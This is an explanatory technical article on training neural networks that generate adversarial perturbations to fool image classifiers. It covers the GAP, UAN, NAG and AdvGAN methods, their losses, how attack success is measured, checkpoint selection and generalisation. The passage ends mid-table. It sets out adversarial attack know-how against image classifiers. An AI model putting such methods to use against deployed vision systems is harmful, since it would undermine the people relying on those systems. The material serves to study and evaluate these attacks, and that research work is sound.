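# Convergence and generalisation of adversarial perturbation generators during training

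## What a perturbation generator is and how it is trained

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a neural network that takes an image and outputs a probability for each class in a fixed list. The perturbation is an array of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, which an attacker adds to the image. The original and altered images look alike to a person. A perturbation generator is a second neural network that outputs such a perturbation in one forward pass, a single run from input to output without a search. Researchers have trained such generators since 2017. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) treats generator-based attacks as one of six families in its benchmark of attacks on unseen classifiers, and *GENADA* (2026) applies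 the method to time series.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to an image, usually measured by one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attack searches the images within ε of the original for one that gives the classifier a high loss, which is the error score that ordinary training reduces. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) allowed 10 under L-infinity and 2,000 under L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so an L2 norm of 2,000 comes to about 5 per value if the change is spread evenly, though it need not be. The paper's L2 generator put a bird-like pattern in one corner of the image, while its L-infinity generator used the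 full allowance across the whole image. A success rate means little without the budget, because budgets differ between studies, and the 2026 benchmark allows 16 where the 2017 paper allowed 10.

An attack is non-targeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the classifier must output one chosen label. A universal perturbation is one fixed array meant to fool the classifier on most images, while an image-dependent perturbation is a new array for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) that universal perturbations exist for the leading classifiers of the time.

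### Searching for each image, or training once

Before generators, the standard way to find an image-dependent perturbation was an iterative search. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the perturbation budget, and repeats. Wang and colleagues run 10 such steps for a non-targeted attack and 300 for a targeted one. The search starts over for each new image and needs the classifier's gradients every time.

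Training a generator means searching over the weights of a network instead of the pixels of each image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into a training stage, which needs a classifier to supply gradients, and an attack stage, which needs only the generator. Poursaeed and colleagues measured an attack time of 0.28 milliseconds per image against Inception-v3, a standard image classifier. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) produced 1,000 adversarial examples in under a hundredth of a second, compared with more than three hours for an optimisation-based search. Neither figure includes the time spent training the generator, so the time saved depends on how many images the attacker means to perturb.

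There is a price in strength. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, write down the two quantities that matter, and on the same images with the same budget they stand in a fixed order:

Σᵢ max over δᵢ of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ≥ max over φ of Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ + G_φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss, xᵢ is an image and yᵢ is its label. The left side uses the best perturbation δᵢ within the budget for each image. The right side uses one set of generator weights φ for all the images, and it cannot exceed the left side because every perturbation the generator outputs is also allowed there. For the same reason, a universal perturbation can do no better than the best image-dependent generator, which could always ignore its input and output the same array for every image.

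That ordering applies to the best attainable loss, which training may not reach. At an L-infinity budget of 10, Poursaeed and colleagues fooled the classifier VGG-19 on 84.1% of images with image-dependent perturbations and on 80.1% with a universal one, as expected. On the closely related VGG-16, the universal perturbation did better, at 83.7% against 80.8%. The image-dependent generator could in principle have produced something just as good, so the training or the choice of loss probably explains the result.

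Because a generator is trained on a set of images, we can ask whether it generalises to new ones. This question doesn't arise when searching for a perturbation separately for each image, since that search has no training set.

### One training step, in detail

Poursaeed and colleagues' method, usually called GAP, is worth knowing in detail because later designs change only parts of it. One training step goes as follows.

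1. The generator f receives an input. For a universal perturbation this is a fixed pattern z of random values between 0 and 1, the same at every step. For an image-dependent perturbation it is the image x itself.
2. The generator outputs an array f(z) of the same size as the image. Poursaeed and colleagues borrowed two architectures from image-to-image translation, and the one built from residual blocks did better in most of their experiments.
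3. The training code multiplies the array by min(1, ε/‖f(z)‖). With ε = 10 under L-infinity, an array whose largest entry is 25 shrinks by a factor of 0.4, and one whose largest entry is 6 passes through unchanged. The output therefore cannot exceed the budget at any point in training.
4. The code adds the scaled array to a training image and clips the sum to the valid range of pixel values. This gives the perturbed image x̂.
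5. The classifier, already trained and with its weights frozen, turns x̂ into class probabilities.
6. The code computes a fooling loss from those probabilities and sends its gradient back through the classifier, the clipping and the scaling to the generator. The optimiser then changes the generator's weights and nothing else.

The last step still uses the frozen classifier. Baluja and Fischer (2017), who describe an earlier system of the same kind in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, state that error derivatives flow through the classifier even though its weights never change. A classifier used this way is called the surrogate classifier. The attacker needs access to its internals during training and can discard it afterwards.

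In the universal case the generator's input never varies, so at any point in training its output is a single array. One could optimise that array directly, but searching for it through a network often works better. At the L2 budget of 2,000, Poursaeed and colleagues reached 94.9% on VGG-19, compared with 84.5% for the older method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which builds the perturbation up image by image. On ResNet-152 the older method did better, reaching 88.5% compared with 79.5%.

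### The GAP losses

For a non-targeted attack, the loss is −log H, where H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. With one true label, H is −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the true class, so the loss is −log(−log p). The loss is 4.6 when p = 0.99, 0.37 when p = 0.5 and −1.5 when p = 0.01, and it has no lower limit.

Poursaeed and colleagues justify the outer logarithm only by its good results in experiments. The slope of the loss with respect to the true class's logit, the raw score from which the classifier computes its probability p, suggests why it helps. If the loss were plain −H, the slope would be 1 − p, which is 0.01 for an image the classifier still gets right with 99% confidence and 0.99 for an image where the true class is already down to 1%. Most of the training signal would then come from images that already fool the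 classifier. With the outer logarithm, the slope becomes (1 − p)/(−log p), which is about 1 for the first image and 0.21 for the second.

For a targeted attack with target class t, the loss is log H, where H is now the cross-entropy with t. Here the logarithm has the opposite effect. The signal is weak when the target class has a probability of 1% and close to full strength at 99%, so the loss can keep falling even if no more images are classified as t. A variant of the non-targeted loss has the same form, with the classifier's least likely class as the target, and gave comparable results.

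Targeted attacks are much harder when a single perturbation has to work on every image. With an L-infinity budget of 10, GAP's universal perturbations made the classifier assign 52.0% of images to the target class, compared with 89.1% for its image-dependent perturbations, both averaged over ten randomly chosen target classes.

### How the other early designs differ

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, called their generator a universal adversarial network (UAN). Its input is a freshly drawn vector of 100 random numbers, so one trained UAN can output many universal perturbations. The first term of the loss compares the log-probability of the class the classifier originally predicted with that of the most probable other class, and stops decreasing once the other class is more probable. The second term is a penalty proportional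 to the norm of the perturbation. Hayes and Danezis also scale the output, starting at about a tenth of the perturbation budget and raising the scaling factor whenever the training loss levels off. A sudden rise in a UAN's success rate during training may therefore only reflect a larger perturbation.

The Network for Adversary Generation, or NAG, also starts from ten random numbers. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) wanted the generator to cover the whole range of universal perturbations that work against a classifier. A generator trained with a fooling loss alone may produce only a few of them, so they added a diversity loss. The fooling loss is −log(1 − q), where q is the probability that remains on the originally predicted class. Unlike GAP's loss, it is bounded below, at zero. The diversity loss compares the classifier's outputs for the same image under two different perturbations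 from the batch, and it falls as those outputs get further apart. The two losses have equal weight.

Xiao and colleagues built AdvGAN, which is image-dependent and adds a discriminator to the generator and frozen classifier. The discriminator learns to tell perturbed images from untouched ones. The generator's loss has one term for fooling the classifier, one for fooling the discriminator, and one that penalises any L2 norm above a chosen bound. This last term is a soft limit, so the perturbation can exceed the bound, though this raises the loss. GAP's scaling makes exceeding the bound impossible. With a soft limit, the actual size of the perturbation depends on the weights in the loss. Baluja and Fischer used a plain L2 penalty, and when they cut its weight to a tenth, one generator's success rate on handwritten digits rose from 69.1% to 95.9%, while the digits became visibly less faithful.

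Whether the discriminator helps the attack is unclear. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Xiao and colleagues report 98.3% attack success with the full loss and 91.1% without the discriminator's term. Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added a discriminative loss to their universal generator. The two experiments used different images, perturbation types and attack goals, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule.

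### Fixed-classifier training and joint training

GAP, UAN and NAG train only the generator. This is fixed-classifier training, an ordinary minimisation of one loss that depends only on the generator's weights. The loss function is not convex, so training can still stall or end at a poor solution, and random batches make the loss curve jitter. But no opposing network alters the function during training. In GAP and NAG the function stays the same throughout, so average losses on the same images can be compared between any two steps. In a UAN it changes each time Hayes and Danezis raise the scaling factor, so losses are comparable only between one increase and the next.

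Joint training updates a classifier as well. Wang and Yu trained the two together from scratch in order to obtain a more robust classifier. With θ for the classifier's weights and φ for the generator's, their objective is

min over θ, max over φ of Σᵢ ℓ(D_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ ℓ(D_θ(xᵢ + εG_φ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

The first sum is the classifier's loss on clean images and the second is its loss on perturbed images, with λ setting the balance between them. The classifier is updated to lower the total and the generator to raise it. Because both networks are changing, attack success may fall because the generator got worse or because the classifier got better, and the curve alone does not show which. The two networks may also keep adjusting to each other without converging.

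Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) formally distinguishes a game from a minimisation problem. Two networks form a game when the loss of each depends on both sets of weights but each controls only its own. The tutorial defines the solution to a game as a local Nash equilibrium, a pair of weight settings at which neither network can lower its own loss by slightly changing its own weights. Finding one is harder than finding the local minimum that solves a minimisation problem. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the classical conditions for global convergence do not hold when both sides are neural networks.

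The tutorial is about generative adversarial networks (GANs), a name that causes some confusion. In a GAN, a generator produces imitation data and a discriminator learns to tell it from real data. "Adversarial" there refers to the contest between the two networks, whereas in "adversarial perturbation" it refers to the doctored input. Mopuri and colleagues describe NAG as a GAN-like framework in which the attacked classifier replaces the discriminator, and the diagrams do look alike, but the classifier's weights are frozen. When the discriminator's weights are replaced by a constant, the generator's cost depends only on the generator's own weights, which gives the minimisation above. The idea of an equilibrium between the networks therefore doesn't apply, and if the success curve swings up and down, the cause must be the step size, the batches or the loss. *Machine vs Machine* (2017) contains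 both arrangements, first training an attack network by gradient descent against a fixed classifier and then treating the pair as a minimax problem.

AdvGAN fits neither description neatly. The attacked classifier stays frozen, but the generator plays a game against a discriminator that learns to tell perturbed images from real ones. Xiao and colleagues also have a version for classifiers they can only query. It alternates between updating the generator and updating a surrogate that copies the hidden classifier's outputs, including those on the newest perturbed images. The surrogate's loss rewards agreement with the hidden classifier, not resistance to the generator. For one digit classifier, alternating the updates raised attack success to 93.4%, from 30.7% with a surrogate trained once in advance.

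### New images and new classifiers

A trained generator can be applied to images outside its training set or used against a classifier other than the surrogate. Whether it succeeds in each case is a separate question, but the literature has used the word "transfer" for both. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains that universal perturbations are called universal because they transfer across images, as opposed to models, and adds that they also transfer well across models.

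The table separates the questions. Its figures are from Hayes and Danezis, who trained a UAN against a VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, under an L-infinity budget. Each figure is an error rate, the share of perturbed images that the classifier mislabels.

| | Surrogate classifier (white-box) | Another classifier (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator's training images** | What training optimises: 64.9% | New classifier only |
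| **Held-out images** | New images only: 66.6% | Both new: 61.2% on ResNet-101, 55.0% on DenseNet |

The left column gives the image generalisation gap, which is success on training images minus success on held-out ones. The gap is −1.7 points, so the attack did slightly better on images it had not trained on. One plausible reason is that the classifier had also learned from the training images and makes fewer mistakes on them even without an attack. The bottom row gives the classifier transfer gap, which is 5.4 points for ResNet-101 and 11.6 for DenseNet. The top right cell is empty because the transfer test used only held-out images. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right changes both the images and the classifier, so it cannot separate their effects on the attack's success.

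The transfer gap can be far larger than this. Baluja and Fischer trained targeted generators that succeeded 82.5% of the time against the surrogate, but 15.7% of the time against a second classifier that differed only in its random initial weights. The gap can also depend on the direction of transfer. The universal perturbation that Poursaeed and colleagues trained on VGG-16 fooled VGG-16 on 93.9% of held-out images and ResNet-152 on 52.2%. The one they trained on ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-152 on 79.5% and VGG-16 on 31.9%.

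## Measuring attack success during training

The success figures quoted so far use different measures. Hayes and Danezis report error rates, whereas Mopuri and colleagues report fooling rates, the share of images whose label the perturbation changes. In an appendix, Hayes and Danezis compare 84.6% for their UAN on VGG-19 with 83.8% for NAG, although NAG's own paper reports the second number as a fooling rate. The VGG-19 that the UAN attacked mislabels about 29% of the ImageNet test images without any perturbation. An image that keeps its wrong label counts towards the error rate but not the fooling rate, so the UAN's 0.8-point lead is not evidence that it is the stronger attack.

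### Several rates from one set of predictions

In this example, the classifier correctly labels 750 of 1,000 test images. The attacker then perturbs all 1,000, and the classifier labels them again. The table groups the images by how the classifier labelled them before and after the perturbation.

| Label before | Label after | Images | Fooling rate | Success on correct images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
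| Right | Wrong | 600 | counts | counts | counts |
| Right | Right | 150 | – | – | – |
| Wrong | A different wrong label | 100 | counts | left out | counts |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | counts | left out | – |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 130 | – | left out | counts |
| **Result** | | 1,000 | 720/1,000 = **72%** | 600/750 = **80%** | 830/1,000 = **83%** |

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, write these rates out formally. Let f(x) be the label the classifier gives to image x, y the true label and δ the perturbation. D is the whole test set and C the part of it that the classifier labels correctly without an attack. Then

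fooling rate = |{x ∈ D : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)}| / |D|

success on correct images = |{x ∈ C : f(x + δ) ≠ y}| / |C|

error rate = |{x ∈ D : f(x + δ) ≠ y}| / |D|

These measures differ as much in practice as in the example. At a perturbation budget of 10, Jeong and colleagues' generator averaged 44.0% success on correctly classified images, a fooling rate of 50.7% and an error rate of 55.9% across 21 ImageNet classifiers.

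Studies name their measures inconsistently. Jeong and colleagues calculate "attack success rate" only over images that were classified correctly before the attack, while the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses the same name for the error rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), which covers attacks on radar image classifiers, calculates "fooling rate" over correctly classified images only. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) divides successful adversarial examples by all adversarial examples. This definition leaves unclear whether the total includes images that were misclassified before the attack. Depending on the definition, the attack in the table has an attack success rate of 80% or 83% and a fooling rate of 72% or 80%.

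*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) gives the usual reason for excluding images that the classifier already gets wrong, which is that these errors should not count as attack successes. Excluding them also has a practical advantage when the classifier is frozen, because the set C stays the same at every checkpoint. In joint training, the classifier's clean accuracy changes as it learns, so the success rate on correctly classified images can change simply because C contains different images.

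Some studies don't compare labels image by image, but calculate success from two accuracies as 1 − (accuracy after the attack)/(accuracy before it). *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this formula, which is exact in that paper because the accuracy after the attack counts only images that the classifier got right before it. If the accuracy after the attack covers every perturbed image, it also includes the 20 corrected images, so the formula underestimates success. Accuracy in the example falls from 75% to 17%, so the formula gives 77.3% instead of the true 80%. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this shortfall in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* for 36 classifiers and 19 attacks, many of them visible alterations such as geometric masks. It averaged 3.09 points, with a standard deviation of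 1.93.

Targeted success is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class t. If 400 of 1,000 images end up in t, targeted success is 40%. The count should leave out images that belong to t, because the classifier already assigns most of them to t without an attack. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, including them gives a targeted success of about 10% before training starts. On ImageNet, including them adds only 0.1%.

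### Accidental corrections

The 20 images that the attack repaired have had a measure of their own since 2025. Jeong and colleagues, who propose it alongside a new training method, call it the Accidental Correction Rate (ACR). With I for the images that the classifier mislabels before the attack,

ACR = |{x ∈ I : f(x + δ) = y}| / |I|

which is 20/250, or 8%, in the example.

Perturbations can correct a sizeable share of misclassified inputs. *MiniFool* (2025) describes an attack that searches for a small change to each input. On about 200 handwritten digits that a simple network had misclassified, the attack changed roughly 80% to the correct label. The true class was probably often the runner-up, so any push away from the wrong class led to the right one. Corrections also depend on the size of the perturbation. When Jeong and colleagues tested their generator on photographs of birds, cars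 and aircraft, the ACR rose from 9.3% at a budget of 2 to 14.4% at a budget of 4, then fell to 5.6% at 16. Success on correctly classified images rose throughout this range, from 1.9% to 75.2%.

The choice of loss should also matter. NAG's loss pushes each image away from the classifier's original prediction, even if that prediction was wrong, whereas the GAP loss pushes it away from the true label. NAG's loss should therefore change more wrong predictions to correct ones by accident.

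The ACR is easy to misread because it is calculated only over the images the model originally misclassified, which are few. At a budget of 4, the attack lowered accuracy from 90.85% to 84.95%, yet Jeong and colleagues compare an ACR of 14% with 8% success on correct images and describe a net gain of 6% in correct predictions. Out of 10,000 images, the attack caused errors on about 718 of the 9,085 that had been classified correctly and corrected about 131 of the 915 that had not.

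Nor does the ACR add information when a study already gives clean accuracy a, success on correct images s and final accuracy a′, since

a′ = a(1 − s) + (1 − a) · ACR

can be solved for it. In the example, 0.17 = 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.08. What these figures cannot supply is the number of images that went from one wrong label to another, and for that a study has to give the fooling rate.

Relations like this are also useful for finding mistakes in reported results. The fooling rate can never be lower than a × s, because every correctly classified image that becomes misclassified has changed its label. For one attack on the bird photographs, Jeong and colleagues list a clean accuracy of 86.9% and 46.1% success on correct images, so at least 40% of the labels must have changed. But they list a fooling rate of 8.5% and an ACR of 50.3%, so the two columns appear to have been swapped.

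### Why the loss and the success rate can part

Training reduces the generator's loss, which is a smooth function of the classifier's probabilities. The success rate is the fraction of images for which some other class has become more probable than the original one, by however small or large a margin.

The size of a drop in NAG's fooling loss, −log(1 − q), does not show how much the fooling rate has changed. Here q is the probability left on the originally predicted class. If training lowers q from 0.99 to 0.60 on every image, the loss drops from 4.61 to 0.92, but the fooling rate stays at zero because the original class is still the most probable. If q later falls from 0.40 to 0.30 while the runner-up stays at 0.35, the loss drops only from 0.51 to 0.36, but the fooling rate rises from 0% to 100%.

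The average loss can improve while the fooling rate gets worse. For example, suppose the attack fools the classifier on one image, with q = 0.45 and another class at 0.50, but fails on a second, with q = 0.99. The average loss is 2.60 and the fooling rate is 50%. If an update changes these values of q to 0.55 and 0.90, the average loss falls to 1.55, but the fooling rate falls to zero. Seeing both fall during training therefore does not prove there is a bug.

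The total loss may also include terms that do not measure fooling. Mopuri and colleagues trained three generators against ResNet-50 with different weights on NAG's diversity loss. The fooling rate was 76.3% with a weight of 10, 86.6% with a weight of 1, and 89.0% with a weight of 0.1. As the fooling rate rose, diversity declined, and the number of labels needed to cover 95% of the classifier's answers fell from 348 to 253. An improvement in the total loss during training may therefore reflect more varied perturbations and no gain in fooling, which is a good reason to plot each term separately.

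Threshold crossings also explain the S-shaped curves that Hayes and Danezis found in their targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. For all ten target classes and all three classifiers, success rose slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The classifiers got some images right only weakly, with almost no difference between the highest probability and that of the target class. For other images, the gap was three to four orders of magnitude. Hayes and Danezis argue that the UAN finds a perturbation early in training that flips the weakly classified images. Most images take longer, so the curve starts flat, and the strongly classified ones flip last, so it ends flat.

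Their published curves plot success against perturbation size, not training time, so they don't test the account of training, which remains a plausible interpretation. Define an image's margin as the log-probability of its current class minus that of the target class. If the perturbation shifts every margin by the same amount s, the attack succeeds on images with a margin below s, and the success curve is the cumulative distribution of the margins. If that distribution has a single peak, the curve is S-shaped, whether s grows because the budget grows or because the generator improves. Real perturbations do not shift all margins equally, but a generator making steady progress can still show a success curve that is flat at both ends. The median margin on held-out images keeps moving in those flat stretches if training is still working.

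### How NAG decides when to stop

Mopuri and colleagues describe a complete procedure for choosing the final generator, and it separates the jobs that different images have to do.

1. They train on 10,000 ImageNet images, ten from each class.
2. They set aside another 1,000 random images as a validation set, meaning images used to compare checkpoints and never to compute gradients.
3. They allow at most 100 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images, and stop where performance on the validation set is best.
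4. They report fooling rates on 50,000 further images, which had no part in training or stopping.

NAG's training saturated at around 60 to 70 epochs for every classifier attacked. That number does not carry over to other set-ups because an epoch has no fixed length, so the number of images processed is a better horizontal axis for plotting attack success. NAG's 60 to 70 epochs of 10,000 images come to 600,000 to 700,000 images. Jeong and colleagues train for a single epoch on 1.2 million images, so their generator is trained on more images than NAG's, but a log with one entry per epoch would show only one point.

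NAG generates perturbations from random inputs, and some work better than others. Against VGG-F, a small early classifier, the fooling rate averaged 94.1% over 100 perturbations from one generator, with a standard deviation of 1.84 points. Ten separate training runs gave fooling rates with a standard deviation of only 0.11 points. Scoring each checkpoint with a single random perturbation will therefore make the curve jump by a couple of points for reasons unrelated to training. Averaging over 100 perturbations reduces this variation to about 0.2 points, and reusing the same random vectors at every checkpoint also helps.

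### Sampling error, and picking the best checkpoint

Even a repeatable generator gets a slightly different score on each sample of test images. If its true success rate is p, the standard error on n independently drawn images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.8 and n = 1,000, that is 1.3 percentage points, so about 95% of samples give a score within about 2.5 points of the true rate. On 50,000 images, the standard error is 0.18 points.

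Hoeffding's inequality gives a more cautious figure that holds for any p and any sample size. The chance that the measured rate p̂ misses the true rate by t or more satisfies

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives t = 4.3 percentage points. This margin applies to one checkpoint chosen before looking at the validation scores.

Picking the best of many checkpoints requires a larger margin of error, because the winner is likely to have scored well partly by chance on the particular validation images. To cover all of 100 checkpoints at once, the allowed failure probability has to be split among them. The condition becomes 200 exp(−2nt²) = 0.05, and t grows to 6.4 points. This margin applies to NAG if the validation score is read after each of 100 epochs.

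If 100 checkpoints all had a true success rate of 80% and independent errors, the best of them would score about 83% on average, roughly three percentage points too high. Real checkpoints are tested on the same images and resemble their neighbours, so their errors are strongly correlated and the bias is smaller, but the validation curve does not show how large it is. Scoring the chosen checkpoint once on a final test set of fresh images removes the bias, and the simple error for a single checkpoint applies again. If the researcher looks at the test score and then goes back to pick another checkpoint, the test set becomes a second validation set.

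Comparing two checkpoints on the same images gives a smaller standard error than treating their success rates as independent, provided that the log records the result for each image. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the attack succeeds on 40 with only the later checkpoint and on 25 with only the earlier one. The later checkpoint's success rate is then 1.5 percentage points higher, with a standard error of 0.8 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 images for each checkpoint, the standard error would be 1.8 points.

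Rates with smaller denominators are noisier. In the worked example, success on correct images is measured on 750 images and the ACR on 250, and a more accurate classifier would leave fewer images for the ACR. Jeong and colleagues attacked three classifiers that averaged 92% clean accuracy on a set of 3,333 aircraft photographs, which leaves about 264 misclassified images for each. One of the ACR changes they report on this set is 0.14 points, averaged over the three classifiers, which is about one image in total. They also criticise earlier work for using arbitrary subsets of test images, and for ImageNet they use the full validation set of 50,000. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses 1,000 images.

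### The noise baseline

Even untrained perturbations can change a classifier's labels. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2019) compared trained generators with Gaussian noise on the ImageNet validation images. At a perturbation budget of 10, the noise changed 23.6% of VGG-19's labels. One generator was trained on chest X-rays against a pneumonia classifier and never received a gradient from an ImageNet classifier. The table gives fooling rates in percent.

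| L-infinity budget | VGG-19, noise | VGG-19, X-ray generator | ResNet-50, noise | ResNet-50, X-ray generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.6 | 40.8 | 18.1 | 22.0 |
| 16 | 33.8 | 62.1 | 25.8 | 34.5 |
| 32 | 61.1 | 88.1 | 47.2 | 62.2 |

The generator's fooling rate on ResNet-50 was 22.0%, but noise alone reached 18.1%, so training contributed about four points. Without the noise columns, the 22.0% would look like modest but real transfer from X-rays to photographs. At a budget of 32, even a 60% fooling rate on VGG-19 would not show that training had helped.

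Many of the labels that noise changes were uncertain to begin with. With noise at a budget of 10, VGG-19 still classified 64.7% of the images correctly. Its clean accuracy is about 71%, so accuracy fell by about six points while nearly a quarter of the labels changed. Noise looks more effective by fooling rate than by the other measures, so the baseline has to use the same measure as the attack.

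A noise baseline also has to use the perturbation budget in the same way as the generator. A trained generator may push most pixel values close to the limit, while Gaussian noise within the same limit leaves many nearly unchanged. Shuffling the pixels of the generator's own perturbation gives a stricter comparison, because it keeps both the L-infinity and L2 norms and changes only the spatial arrangement.

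Error rates need a second baseline, the classifier's error rate on unperturbed images. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the generator-based attacks produce error rates from 51% to almost 100% on VGG-16. Against a classifier trained on perturbed images to resist them, the same attacks all produce error rates between 38% and 46%. This narrow range suggests that most of those errors would occur without the attacks.

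### What to record

A success curve on its own cannot settle the questions raised above once training is over. A useful log has an entry at regular intervals, counted in images seen, with the following contents:

- The label of each validation image before and after the attack, together with the true label. All the rates in this section follow from these, and so do image-by-image comparisons between checkpoints.
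- The same counts for a fixed sample of the training images, scored with the generator's weights held still. An average taken over an epoch mixes many versions of the generator.
- Each term of the loss separately, on both sets of images, and the median margin with its upper and lower quartiles.
- The norm the perturbation actually reached, along with the budget and any scaling factor.
- The learning rate, the random seed and the random vectors used for scoring.
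- The generator's weights. In joint training the log also needs the classifier's weights and its clean accuracy at the same moment.

Researchers need to record some facts only once: the scores for clean and noisy images, the lists of training, validation and test images, the amount of computation used and the exact version of every classifier. Wang and colleagues point out that the widely used torchvision library has replaced its ResNet weights with more robust ones, so attacks on "ResNet-50" in two studies may have targeted different networks. They also recommend saving perturbed images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. A generator outputs fractional pixel values, but a PNG file normally stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving can shift each value by up to half a unit, or 5% of the allowed change at a budget of 10. JPG compression alters the image further.

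## Why success on training images may not carry over to new images

With tens of thousands of training images, the image generalisation gap is usually small. Hayes and Danezis trained their UAN against ImageNet classifiers on 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000, under an L2 budget of 2,000. VGG-19's error rate was 88.9% on the training images and 86.0% on the new ones, and ResNet-152's rates were 91.8% and 91.4%. Sampling error could explain the 0.4-point gap on ResNet-152, but not the 2.9-point gap on VGG-19. Under an L-infinity budget of 10, no gap on the three ImageNet classifiers exceeded 0.8 points. These comparisons isolate the gap better than the CIFAR-10 one in the earlier table, because the ImageNet classifiers had not trained on either set of images.

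A perturbation trained on few images can succeed much less often on new images than on its training images, but a low success rate on new images doesn't prove that it has overfitted. An attack that succeeds on 95% of its training images and 40% of new ones has overfitted, and more training images should help. If it succeeds on 40% of both, training never found a good perturbation and needs more updates or better ones. Most experiments on the number of training images report only the success rate on new images, so readers can't tell which problem caused a low rate.

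### How a perturbation fits its training images

A simplified calculation shows where overfitting comes from. Suppose that the gradient of the attack loss for image i is s + uᵢ, where s is the same for every image and uᵢ belongs to that image alone. The image-specific parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to s and to one another. R is the squared length of uᵢ divided by the squared length of s. If training points the perturbation along the average gradient of n images and scales it to an L2 norm of ε, the loss rises by approximately

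on a training image: ε‖s‖ · √(1 + R/n)

on a new image: ε‖s‖ / √(1 + R/n)

With R = 100, and taking ε‖s‖ as the unit, this gives:

| Training images | Rise in loss, training image | Rise in loss, new image |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 500 | 1.10 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 50 images, much of the budget goes into directions that help only on those 50. Once n is far above R, adding images changes almost nothing. Real gradients change as the perturbation grows, and nobody has measured R for the attacks in this section, so the numbers are only illustrative. But the calculation suggests why the number of images might matter a lot in one study and not at all in another. The second study may have used many more images relative to R.

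A universal perturbation for 224 × 224 images has 150,528 adjustable values, many more than there are images in a set of 500 or 10,000. It can't fit every image separately, mostly because all the images have to share one perturbation budget. An image-dependent generator can use the whole budget on each image. In the example, the best perturbation for a single image raises the loss by √(1 + R), or about 10 units, compared with 1 for the shared direction. A large enough generator could memorise such a perturbation for every training image, but it gets the same benefit on new images only if it has learned to compute uᵢ from the image. The generator's extra capacity therefore allows both higher success on new images and a larger gap between success on training images and on new ones.

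Image-dependent generators do better than single universal perturbations on new images with some losses but not others. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification*, trained both kinds of attack on 20,000 ImageNet images and tested them on ImageNet's validation images. With negative cross-entropy as the loss, image-dependent generators fooled VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 98.9% of images on average, and universal perturbations on 94.2%. With a loss that makes the classifier's raw scores for the clean and perturbed image less similar, universal perturbations did slightly better on average, at 96.1% against 95.6%. The gap was larger on ResNet-50, at 94.8% against 89.4%.

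### When a few images dominate

Unlike the calculation above, the cross-entropy loss does not give every training image equal weight. It has no upper limit, so one image that the classifier gets completely wrong can raise the average by any amount while the attack fails on all the others. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) identifies this as a reason for slow convergence. The gradients are just as uneven, a problem that the outer logarithm in GAP's non-targeted loss reduces.

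Zhang, Ruan and colleagues also use a logarithm, replacing each image's cross-entropy H with log(1 + H). An image whose original class has fallen to 1% probability then has about 18 times as much influence on the perturbation as one still at 99%, instead of 99 times as much. On CIFAR-10 this gave a higher success rate than plain cross-entropy through most of training. *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) instead caps each image's loss at 9, so an image contributes no gradient once its original class has a probability below about 0.012%.

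### Noisy gradients, lost magnitudes and sharp optima

Each update uses a small batch of images, so its gradient includes parts specific to those images. In the example with R = 100, the image-specific part of the gradient from a batch of 10 is about three times as long as the shared part. Most of this image-specific noise should cancel over many updates.

It cancels less well if each update keeps only the sign of the gradient. Stochastic projected gradient descent (SPGD), a common way to optimise a universal perturbation without a generator, moves every pixel value by the same fixed amount in whichever direction raises the batch's loss. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two successive gradients for four pixel values:

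| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second batch | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of gradients | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
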